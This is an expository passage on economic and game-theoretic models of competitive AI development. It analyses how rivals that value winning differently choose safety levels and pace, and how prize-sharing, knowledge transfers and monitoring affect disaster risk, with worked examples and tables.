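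A more serious objection is that a rival's system can also cause the disaster. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning. Every player then uses its technology, and the least restricted technology determines the chance of disaster. A player that is more careful than its most reckless competitor lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match.

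As a result, all the players end up equally reckless, and their recklessness depends only on the highest value any of them places on winning. If every player loses 1 in a disaster, prizes of 4 and 1 have the same equilibria as prizes of 4 and 4, while two prizes of 2.5 can support more careful equilibria. So for the same average prize, disagreement now makes the race more dangerous, which is the opposite of the earlier result.

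The reassuring argument depends on the sceptical side's caution reducing the overall risk. It does if the first powerful AI decides the race and the losers' systems are never used. If several developers deploy at about the same time and any one of their systems could go badly wrong, Polborn's assumption is closer to the truth, and having a sceptical rival doesn't make anyone safer.

### Sharing the prize with the laggard

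If the laggard's stake limits how safe the leader can be, the most direct remedy is to make losing less bad for the laggard. Suppose the laggard values the prize at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −1. Its stake is 0.5, and with a gap of 0.3 the leader's safety is 0.6. Now suppose the leader promises the laggard 40% of the prize if the leader wins. A rival's safe win is then worth 0.4 to the laggard, its stake falls to 0.3, and the leader can be completely safe.

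The promise can leave the leader better off. Suppose the leader values the prize at 4 and a disaster at −1. Without the promise, it expects 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2. With the promise, it keeps 60% of the prize for certain, which is worth 2.4. A fixed payment worth 0.4 to both sides would be cheaper and leave the leader with 3.6, because the sceptical laggard does not believe the prize is enormous and so values a share of it less than the leader does. A payment to someone the laggard does not care about would lower the leader's own prize while leaving its safety at 0.6.

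The pledge to good causes that Bova and colleagues propose can also leave the leader better off. Suppose both stakes are 0.5, the gap is 0.3, and each firm again regards a donation as 20% as bad as a disaster. By their formulas, the smallest pledge that makes the leader completely safe is about 45% of the prize. This pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.91, and no other pledge would raise it further.

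Firms can also gain by signing an agreement to donate their winnings before anyone knows who is ahead. In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, firms would agree to give away the whole prize if they considered the donations no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. Firms are more willing to join when the competition is more dangerous, and they seldom want to leave once they learn who is ahead. The agreement's weak point is enforcement, because a firm that wins an enormous prize may also gain the power to ignore its promise.

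Prize-sharing also works in Tan's model. If the loser receives a share S of the prize, the winner keeps 1 − S but gives up the S it would have received by losing. Launching first is then better only if (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I. If launching costs 10 and both sides value the prize at 100, a share of 40% delays the launch until the chance of success is 50%, the same threshold as when the rival valued the prize at 20. A sceptical rival also needs a smaller share to have no reason to launch before success is certain. It needs 25% if it values the prize at 20, compared with 45% for a rival that values it at 100.

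A leader can offer knowledge instead of money. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that do AI research over many periods. Research sometimes produces a discovery, which brings immediate benefits, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches transformative AI, which gives it a lasting gain and its rival a lasting loss. Under the agreement they study, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes. If either state breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

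When ordinary discoveries have little value, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without an agreement. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". When they are more valuable, even a hopeless laggard may keep doing research for the immediate benefits, and an agreement may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, an agreement is possible when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its knowledge to itself.

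Lower stakes do not always help. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loss from coming second from 4 to 1 in the same example, no agreement is possible, whatever the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would let the leader reach transformative AI first, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to share anything, so both states continue the research that causes accidents. The example lowers the stakes for both states, so it is only suggestive for a race with one sceptic. But it shows that a company can lose interest in coming first and still build risky systems for the ordinary profits.

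Sharing knowledge with the laggard has one advantage over paying it to stay out of the race. If the leader pays, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money and race at once. If the leader instead hands over older discoveries, the gap stays constant, so the laggard can still threaten to return.

Sharing too much can reduce safety, however, because safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues depends on the gap as well as on the laggard's stake. If a transfer of knowledge lowered the laggard's stake from 0.5 to 0.3 but also halved the gap from 0.3 to 0.15, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. A leader does better to share its AI's output or outdated knowledge than knowledge that would help the laggard catch up.

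Stafford and Trager examine the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as their historical case. In 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a draft that banned the spread of weapons technology. Many states without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then revised the text, and the 1968 version promised the other states help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. The evidence that the exchange itself worked is mixed. Some studies find that states that receive civilian help are more likely to seek the bomb, though one of them also finds that states that sign the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme.

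## Why the side that wants the prize more may cut more corners

In the races where a sceptical rival let the leader slow down, the slightly faster side was certain to win. Any more speed gained the leader nothing, however much it valued the prize. A lead in AI research rarely guarantees a win. A company with an 80% chance of winning may be able to raise it to 85% by going faster, and how much risk it will take to do so depends on how much it values the prize.

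### When luck helps to choose the winner

In the contest used earlier, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The economist Gordon Tullock published this model in 1980. It works like a raffle in which buying twice as many tickets as your rival gives you a two-in-three chance of winning, but you cannot be certain of winning as long as your rival holds a ticket.

Call the efforts x₁ and x₂ and the prizes V₁ and V₂, where the first side is the convinced one. Its expected payoff is V₁x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁. A little more effort raises its chance of winning by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² per unit, so it keeps adding effort until V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² has fallen to 1, the cost of a unit. The sceptical side stops where V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² equals 1. Both expressions equal 1, so V₁x₂ = V₂x₁, which means that the efforts are in the same proportion as the prizes. Substituting this back gives

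**convinced side's effort = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²**

**sceptical side's effort = V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)²**

| Prizes | Convinced side's effort | Sceptical side's effort | Total | Winner's average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 20 and 10 | 4.44 | 2.22 | 6.67 | 3.70 |
| 10 and 5 | 2.22 | 1.11 | 3.33 | 1.85 |
| 13.3 and 6.7 | 2.96 | 1.48 | 4.44 | 2.47 |
| 15 and 5 | 2.81 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 2.34 |

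When one side's prize doubles from 10 to 20, its effort rises by 78% and its rival's falls by only 11%, so total effort rises by a third. In the all-pay auction, where the highest effort always wins, the same change leaves that side's effort unchanged and reduces total effort by a quarter.

The last two rows have the same average prize as the first. Total effort falls as the gap between the prizes grows, but the convinced side tries harder than it did when the prizes were equal. Its effort peaks at 2.96, when its prize is twice its rival's, and stays above the equal-prize level of 2.5 until its prize is about 4.2 times its rival's. After that, its rival tries so little that the convinced side can win with less effort.

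Even in this contest, the sceptical side's prize limits the convinced side's effort. The first formula equals V₂ multiplied by the square of the convinced side's chance of winning, so that side's effort is always less than V₂. Against a rival with a prize of 10, a side with a prize of 100 puts in 8.3, and it would put in less than 10 however large its prize. The limit is higher than in the auction, where the convinced side's effort would average only 5.

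A side may also try harder because effort costs it less. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives each contestant its own prize and its own cost per unit of effort. A side's behaviour in such a contest depends on its prize divided by its cost. A company that expects half as much from winning as its rival will cut just as many corners if corner-cutting is also half as costly for it.

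### How decisive a small advantage is

The raffle and the auction are two cases of one formula. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, compare contests in which the first side's chance of winning is x₁^α/(x₁^α + x₂^α), where x₁ and x₂ are the two sides' efforts. The exponent α measures *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. A side that puts in 10% more effort than the other wins 51% of the time if α = 0.5, 52% if α = 1 (the raffle) and 72% if α = 10. In the auction, α is infinite and the side with more effort always wins.

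The next table shows the convinced side's effort when the sceptical side's prize is 10. The figures come from solving the contest for each exponent α, and they are averages when α is 2 or more.

| Convinced side's prize | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.43 | 4.44 | 5.29 | 5 |
| 40 | 4.44 | 6.40 | 5.29 | 5 |
| 100 | 9.13 | 8.26 | 5.29 | 5 |

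At α = 0.5, the convinced side's effort grows with its prize without limit. At α = 1.5, its effort grows only until its prize is about 1.6 times the rival's. At that point, an effort of 5.29 leaves the sceptical side with nothing to gain from competing, so the sceptical side begins to stay out some of the time, and the convinced side has no reason to go beyond 5.29. At α = 2, the convinced side's own prize no longer affects its effort.

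So the reassuring argument from the auction still holds if a little luck affects who wins, although a lot of luck overturns it. José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm showed, as Mealem and Nitzan report, that every contest with α of 2 or more has an equilibrium equivalent to the auction's. A contest may have other equilibria, but Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, gives conditions under which all of them lead to the same payoffs and total effort as the auction.

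Luck does not always make a contest less safe. In the first row of the table, where the prizes are equal, less decisive contests produce less effort. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, similarly find that when an AI race can cause disasters, a more decisive race is at least as dangerous as a less decisive one under most of the assumptions they try. In their model, when speed counts for less, a laggard that takes large risks wins more often, but most developers also have less reason to take risks, and the second effect is usually stronger.

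In Gan's model of three competing labs, a lab a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the commercial prize only 55% of the time. Halving the decisiveness of the contest lengthens the dangerous stretch of development from 18 months to 29 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling the decisiveness raises that probability to 81%, and the labs then put as much computing power into research as the model allows.

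The ordering can reverse when the prizes are very unequal. In the last row of the table, the convinced side tries hardest in the least decisive contest. Mealem and Nitzan report a similar finding by Hanming Fang for total effort, which is higher in the raffle than in the auction once the larger prize is more than about 2.4 times the smaller. Their explanation is that competition in the auction depends mainly on how close the two prizes are, while competition in the raffle depends on this much less. Under either rule, total effort falls when the prizes move further apart but their sum stays the same. For all-pay auctions, the economist Yoon finds that a larger sum raises total spending while more inequality lowers it.

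The threat of catastrophe dampens the effect of a larger prize. A catastrophe would destroy the larger prize too, so a lab weighs the added danger against the percentage by which speed raises its expected payoff. Gan assumes equal prizes, but the formula for a lab's gain from arriving early also works for unequal ones. For three level labs, arriving a month sooner raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5% through better odds of winning. If one lab's prize were twice as large, its gain would be 3.3%, before its rivals respond. The gain would stay below 5% however large the prize became.

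### When neither side knows who is ahead

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, so the race is as decisive as it can be. But if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team can't tell whether it is already far enough ahead. Extra speed might always decide the race, so ignorance has much the same effect as luck, and each side's own stake in winning affects how fast it chooses to go.

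The solution below again extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to unequal stakes, with two teams and a capability range µ of 1. The convinced side has a stake of 1 and the sceptical side has a stake of 0.8, and each side knows the other's stake. The convinced side's safety level is s₁ and the sceptical side's is s₂, so g = s₂ − s₁ is how much more careful the sceptical side is.

- The sceptical side wins with probability (1 − g)²/2 and the convinced side wins otherwise. If they are equally careful, g is 0 and each wins half the time.
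- If either side lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by (1 − g)ε.
- Winning instead of losing is worth s₁ to the convinced side, which gets nothing from a rival's win. It is worth s₂ − 0.2s₁ to the sceptical side, which values a rival's safe win at 0.2.
- The extra risk matters to a side only if it would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε times its chance of winning.

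Each side stops where its gain equals its loss:

(1 − g)s₁ = 1 − (1 − g)²/2

(1 − g)(s₂ − 0.2s₁) = (1 − g)²/2

In the solution, the convinced side chooses a safety level of about 0.556 and the sceptical side chooses about 0.593. The convinced side wins 53.6% of the time. The chance of disaster is therefore 0.536 × 0.444 + 0.464 × 0.407, or about 43%.

When both sides have the same stake, the chance of disaster is 50% at a stake of 1, 44% at 0.9 and 37.5% at 0.8. If both start at 0.8 and one moves to 1 because it becomes convinced that the prize is larger, the risk rises from 37.5% to 43%. If both start at 1 and one loses interest and drops to 0.8, the risk falls from 50% to 43%. The risk with stakes of 0.8 and 1 is less than two percentage points lower than with both at 0.9.

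Almost all of this small improvement comes from the sceptical side. The convinced side is about as careful as it would be if both stakes were 0.9. Facing a sceptical rival does make it more careful, since its safety would be only 0.5 against an equally convinced one, but its own stronger desire for the prize cancels this effect.

Wider disagreements have larger effects, and not always in the same direction.

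| Average stake | Unequal stakes | Disaster risk, equal stakes | Disaster risk, unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 and 0.8 | 44% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 1 and 0.6 | 38% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 1 and 0.4 | 29% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 1 and 0.2 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0% | 12% |

Disagreement makes the race safer in the first four rows and more dangerous in the last. Two sides with stakes of 0.5 both take every precaution, so a side that comes to want the prize less has no more precautions to add. The side that comes to want it more lowers its safety to 0.82, and it wins two thirds of the time. Milder disagreement around the same average has a milder effect, with stakes of 0.7 and 0.3 giving a risk of about 4%. In this model, disagreement can make the race safer when both sides would otherwise have cut corners, but it makes the race more dangerous when both would have been careful.

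The same danger is starker in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where each state can only pause completely or race with a 15% risk of disaster. With two evenly matched states and the lower setting for technological uncertainty, it is an equilibrium for both to pause if both stakes are 0.3, and there is then no risk. If the stakes are 0.55 and 0.05, their equations imply that the sceptical state pauses whatever its rival does, and the convinced state races anyway. The convinced state then wins 82% of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 12%. It would still win half the time if it paused too, but it wants the prize too much to accept even odds.

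### Whose corner-cutting counts

Total effort in the raffle is 11% lower with prizes of 13.3 and 6.7 than with two prizes of 10. The winner's average effort is 1% lower, and the convinced side's effort is 19% higher. If effort stands for corner-cutting, the disagreement makes the race safer when either side's corner-cutting can cause a disaster, leaves it almost unchanged when only the winner's can, and makes it more dangerous when only the convinced side's can.

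In the raffle, the side that wants the prize more cuts more corners and also wins more often. If only the winner's corner-cutting affects safety, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, these two effects nearly cancel the benefit of having a careful rival.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) considers both that assumption and another, in which each developer may independently cause a disaster, whoever wins. If two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding one, the chance that neither causes one is 81%. Under this second assumption, a sceptical side's caution lowers the risk of disaster even if that side loses the race.

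Emery and colleagues allow for cases in between by giving the winner's precautions one weight and the losers' another. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the losers' weight grows, because losers tend to be laggards, which cut more corners, and because every developer is somewhat tempted to rely on the precautions of others. Strong rivalry also adds more danger when the losers' weight is larger.

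We can combine their weights with the unequal stakes of 1 and 0.8 from the previous example, again with unknown capabilities. If the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally, the convinced side's safety is 0.29, the sceptical side's is 0.43, and the chance of disaster is 64%. If both stakes were 0.9, the chance of disaster would be 69%. Disagreement therefore lowers the risk by more than five percentage points, compared with less than two when only the winner's precautions counted, but the race is much more dangerous overall.

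If the most reckless side alone sets the danger, as in Polborn's model, the convinced side's effort matters most, and disagreement can easily make the race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh use a related rule in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond what current safety knowledge can handle. A firm that is behind doesn't change the danger by catching up or holding back. If the convinced side is in front, a sceptical rival can make the world safer only by changing what the convinced side does.

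A side that is extremely convinced of the prize's value may still be careful. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If better performance makes a system harder to secure, making computing power cheaper for one developer often lowers safety at first. But if the price becomes low enough, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford plenty of both safety and performance. This happens whether every developer can cause a disaster or only the winner can.

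The result about prices also applies to beliefs. A developer that cares ten times as much about both winning the prize and avoiding a disaster makes the same choices as one that pays a tenth of the price for computing power. So a side that cares somewhat more than its rival about both can make the race more dangerous, while one that cares vastly more can make it safer. A side that cares more only about the prize won't necessarily become careful, and no side can use more computing power than it can buy.

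### When a side believes its own AI is safer

A developer may also race because it fears what its rival would build. In the basic version of Tan's model, the expected harm from a disaster has no effect on whether a side wants to launch first. It does have an effect if a side thinks its own system is more likely to work than its rival's. Let π_self be the chance it gives its own system and π_rival the chance it gives its rival's. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the gain from going first instead of second is

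**π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)**

where V is the prize, I the cost of launching and D the loss from a disaster. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the harm that the side expects to prevent by keeping its rival from launching.

Suppose that launching costs 10, a disaster would cost 100, and a side thinks both systems have an 80% chance of working. It will want to go first if 0.8 × V is more than 10, so the prize V must be more than 12.5. Now suppose it lowers its estimate of the rival's system to 75%. The saviour premium is 100 × 0.05 = 5, and the prize it needs falls by half, to (10 − 5)/0.8 = 6.25.

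The premium grows with the loss from a disaster. If that loss is 200, the premium is 10, which covers the whole cost of launching, so the side would go first even for no prize. The people most afraid of AI can therefore have the strongest reason to race. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, as examples of this reasoning, since each has justified competing at the frontier by pointing to the dangers of leaving it to others.

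A side with little interest in the prize can therefore behave like a convinced one. In the earlier example with a launch cost of 10 and a disaster loss of 50, a sceptical side with a prize of 20 wanted to go first only once its chance of success reached 50%. If it believes its system is always five points safer than its rival's, it gains a premium of 2.5 and will go at 37.5%. The convinced side, which had been waiting until just before 50%, now has to launch just before 37.5%. At the learning rate used earlier, that leaves less than five years for safety research instead of seven.

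But a side that believes its own system is safer may be right, and then the world is better off if that side goes first. If the two sides have 80% and 75% chances of avoiding disaster, having the safer one go first cuts the risk from 25% to 20%. Such differences are quite possible, since, as Tan points out, two developers that invest different amounts in safety research would end up with systems of different quality.

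This defence works only if the safer side does not rush, because launching earlier leaves less time for safety research. Suppose the rival would launch after about 14 years with a 75% chance of success, and the safer side would have reached 80% by then. If the safer side launches two years earlier to make sure of being first, its chance of success is slightly below the rival's 75%.

Both sides may also believe that they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. Each then values winning more because it believes it would be saving the world from the other, and both are willing to launch sooner than they would if they trusted each other's work.

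Helping the more careful side is not always wise, even for an outsider who knows which side that is. Jensen and colleagues examine subsidies for a developer that takes safety more seriously than its competitors because it believes safety is harder to achieve. A subsidy usually makes the race safer if the difference in beliefs is large, but often makes it more dangerous if the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

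## Whether the less convinced side drops out or is drawn into the race

When the convinced side speeds up, the sceptical side is less likely to win a prize it didn't much want, which gives it a reason to drop out. But it may also conclude that the danger is now there whatever it does, so it might as well try to win. Which reaction is more likely depends mainly on how much the sceptical side would lose by speeding up.

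### Two countries that each choose a pace

The two-country game by Abraham and colleagues shows how a sceptic can end up racing. A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Here A − B is the advantage of coming first, and x is a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating one, compared with 0.5 when both move at the same pace. The last term, c, is the harm from the added danger, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

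Suppose x = 0.3, c = 3 and B = 0. The table gives a country's expected payoffs when it believes A − B is 10 and when it believes A − B is 20.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if A − B is 10 | Payoff if A − B is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Normal | 4 | 11 |
| Normal | Accelerated | 0 | 3 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 2 | 7 |

If both countries believe the advantage is 10, they can both stay cautious, because a country that broke away would get 4 instead of 5. If one comes to believe the advantage is 20, it does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. The sceptical country then gets 0 if it stays cautious and 2 if it accelerates, so it accelerates too. It would have preferred a cautious race, but its rival has already exposed it to the danger, and holding back would not undo that. By their own estimates, both countries end up worse off than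 if they had stayed cautious, with the convinced one getting 7 instead of 10 and the sceptical one 2 instead of 5.

Tan contrasts the RAND game, in which the countries decide before the race begins, with a race already under way, in which the harm a disaster would cause no longer deters anyone. But that harm also stops deterring anyone in the RAND game as soon as one country accelerates.

The result relies on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues have not modelled the extra risk when both accelerate, but they list it as an extension. Suppose the second country's acceleration would add another 3 to the cost. The sceptic would then get 5 − 6 = −1 by accelerating and 0 by holding back, so it stays out. In general, it joins in only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is more than its own acceleration would add to its costs. For this sceptic, that expression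 equals 2, so any addition above 2 keeps it out.

The added cost could also be money. If accelerating meant spending 3 on chips and electricity, the sceptic would stay out. But the convinced country would have to spend the same amount, and it would accelerate against a cautious rival only if it thought the advantage of coming first was more than 30.

If the danger depends only on whether the *winner* accelerated, the sceptic still accelerates. It would expect 2 from accelerating, but only 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.9 from holding back, which would sometimes let it win safely. It would hold back only if it thought the advantage was below 4.5.

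The next table compares equal and unequal beliefs with the same average.

| Beliefs about A − B | Second country adds no danger | Second country adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | Both can stay cautious | Both stay cautious |
| 18 and 6 | Both accelerate | Only the convinced country accelerates |
| 18 and 18 | Both accelerate | Both accelerate |
| 24 and 12 | Both accelerate | Only the convinced country accelerates |

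In the first two rows, disagreement ends a cautious race under either assumption. In the last two rows, disagreement makes the race safer only if the second country would have added to the danger.

### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

When both countries in the RAND game believe the advantage is 10, their game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does, but a hunter who expects the other to leave will go after a hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

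The distinction matters for any agreement to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma each side wants to cheat, so the agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt each side only needs assurance that the other is complying. Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

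Whether a side is in a stag hunt depends on how it values the prize. Suppose nothing changes if nobody builds the dangerous system, and there is a disaster with probability q if anybody does. A side that builds while its rival holds back expects (1 − q)V − qD, where V is the value of the prize and D is the loss from a disaster. It would rather hold back too if q is above V/(V + D). But if its rival builds anyway, joining does not change q, so it joins as long as it prefers its own win to its rival's.

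With D = 1, the sceptical side (V = 1) holds back alongside a cautious rival if the risk of disaster is above 50%, while the convinced side (V = 4) does so only if the risk is above 80%. If the risk is 70%, the sceptic is in a stag hunt and would hold back if its rival did. The convinced side is in a prisoner's dilemma and builds regardless, so the sceptic builds too.

An enforced agreement could still appeal to the convinced side at this level of risk. If both sides build and have even chances of winning, the convinced side expects 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 − 0.7 = −0.1, which is slightly worse than if nobody builds. If the risk were 60%, it would expect 0.2 and would prefer the race to any agreement.

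How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect the 50% and 80% thresholds, because a rival that holds back can't win. It matters only when a side doubts that its rival is holding back. Someone who wants to race because a rival's victory would be terrible is therefore relying on distrust of the rival, which monitoring could address. Monitoring would do little to restrain someone who wants to race because the prize is enormous.

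In the model of Roussel and colleagues, where a winner that raced brings a 15% risk of disaster, a sceptical state does sometimes stay out. For evenly matched states and the lower setting for technological uncertainty, their equations imply three kinds of behaviour:

- With a stake of up to about 0.10, a state pauses whatever its rival does.
- With a stake between about 0.10 and 0.39, it can pause if its rival pauses, but races if its rival races.
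- With a stake above about 0.39, it races whatever its rival does.

So a rival with a stake of 0.55 would still draw a fairly sceptical state, with a stake of 0.2, into the race, and the risk of disaster would be 15%. A state with a stake of 0.05 would stay out, as in the earlier example, but the risk would still be 12%. If both states had stakes of 0.375, the average of 0.55 and 0.2, they could both pause and there would be no risk.

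### A sceptic's reaction as a deterrent

A sceptic that is ready to join the race can make the convinced side more careful. In the RAND game with beliefs of 20 and 10, the convinced country accelerates hoping to get 11 but gets 7, because the sceptic accelerates too. If it could foresee this, it would prefer to stay cautious and get 10. In a game played only once, it can't react to what the sceptic does, but Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again every round until one develops AGI.

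Suppose that each country sees what the other did in the last round, and that both accelerate for good once either has done so. Let p be the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round. A country that breaks away has its rival at a disadvantage for only one round, but the danger stays. If ordinary AI earns the same at either pace in the meantime, it does better to stay cautious when

**(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.**

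For the convinced country this becomes 4(1 − p) < 3. It stays cautious unless there is more than a 75% chance that AGI will arrive before the sceptic can respond.

This deterrent works only if the sceptic would join in. If a second accelerating country would add 3 to the cost, the sceptic would rather stay out. Knowing this, the convinced country can accelerate in every round and get 11 instead of 10. If the sceptic would retaliate, it may be that neither country accelerates.

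The sceptic also has to react quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can keep pace with safety research or race ahead of it. Racing ahead exposes both firms to a risk of disaster, but a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. New capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, so it can build a lead before its rival responds.

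Their equations also apply to firms with different expectations. Suppose safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's capabilities, a disaster arrives at a rate of 0.9 once capabilities are ahead of safety, and future profits are discounted at a rate of 3. A rival's progress reduces a firm's profits at a rate of 1. If the firm expects its profits to grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability, the threat of a race deters it from racing as long as its rival would find out within 0.61 units of time. If it expects a rate of 2.7, the limit falls to 0.05 units. At a rate of 3, it would race even if its rival could respond at once.

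These are differences in how fast a firm expects profits to *grow* as its AI improves. As in the earlier models, multiplying all of a firm's expected profits by ten would change nothing.

A sceptical firm in this model has no reason to drop out once an equally capable firm starts racing. Danger depends only on the most capable firm, and development costs nothing, so a sceptic that held back would lose profit without reducing the danger. In reality, training a frontier model is very expensive, and a company that expects little from winning can save that money by dropping out. The model therefore probably overstates how readily a sceptic would join the race.

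*Racing to Ruin* adds a problem of trust. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. Such a rival could represent a company too convinced of the prize to be restrained. In the case they analyse, two ordinary firms would each stop if the other did. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Trust has to be high to make it unlikely that two ordinary firms race forever. So even a sceptical firm may race because it suspects that its rival is convinced.

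Faster detection does not always solve this problem, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, before further improvement restores it.

### Labs that can speed up a little

In the models so far, a sceptic has mostly had to choose between racing and holding back, but a real company can also speed up or slow down slightly. In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A larger share brings the finish closer but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

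A lab will accept another month of delay only if the extra month removes enough danger. Gan calls the required reduction the lab's hurdle. A hurdle of 5% means, roughly, that a month's delay must improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a twentieth, for example from 50% to 52.5%. For N equal labs the hurdle is

**Nr + κ(N − 1)π,**

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early finish improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In Gan's main example there are three labs, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The hurdle is then about 8.3% a month, and nine tenths of it comes from the contest for the prize. The labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule described earlier, the hurdle would be 0.25%, capability research would take 0.06% of computing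 power, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

If only one of the three labs slows to that pace, the other two cut their share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. Gan therefore expects little from a voluntary pledge on speed, and expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

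Rivals do not always slow down when one lab does. A lab whose rival slows has a better chance of winning, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But extra speed may also improve its odds by more than before, which is a reason to hurry. Let Π be the prize and B the value a lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whoever wins. When one lab slows slightly in a race between equals, the others slow too if

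**Π/B > N(N − 2).**

With two labs this is always true. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's main example is exactly at the boundary, so the other two labs respond only if the slowdown isn't very small. The same condition applies when a rival speeds up. A lab with a modest prize tends to slow down in a crowded industry, but tends to speed up too if it has only one rival.

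A crowded industry can also keep sceptical firms in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Such a firm might wish that nobody were racing and still prefer to stay in.

### Two labs with unequal prizes

If the labs' prizes differ, Gan's derivation gives lab i a hurdle of

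**N[r + κp(1 − p)Πᵢ/(Πᵢp + B)],**

where Πᵢ is the lab's own prize and p is its chance of winning. For two labs with even odds and Gan's values of r and κ, the hurdle is 3.7% a month if the prize is 1.5 times B, 5.0% if it is 3 times B and 6.1% if it is 6 times B. Each doubling of the prize adds less than the one before, and the hurdle stays below 8% however large the prize is.

But the odds won't stay even, because the convinced lab goes faster. In the next table, the convinced lab's prize is 6 times B and the sceptical lab's is 1.5 times B.

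| Convinced lab's chance of winning | Convinced lab's hurdle | Sceptical lab's hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| 70% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

As the convinced lab pulls ahead, its hurdle falls quickly because it is already likely to win, and so has more to lose and less to gain from extra speed. The sceptical lab's hurdle rises a little until its own chance of winning drops to about 39%, and then falls. The sceptical lab responds to a faster rival by speeding up before that point and easing off after it. A lab with a prize of 6 times B would keep speeding up until its chance fell to 27%.

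People in a weak position may not ease off as the formula predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

We can find where the two labs end up by solving Gan's equations for both at once, keeping the other settings of the main example.

| Prizes, as multiples of B | Months until each lab finishes | Chance of catastrophe |
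|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 32 and 32 | 43% |
| 6 and 1.5 | 27 and 31 | 50% |
| 6 and 6 | 24 and 24 | 61% |
| 2.7 and 2.7 | 28 and 28 | 52% |

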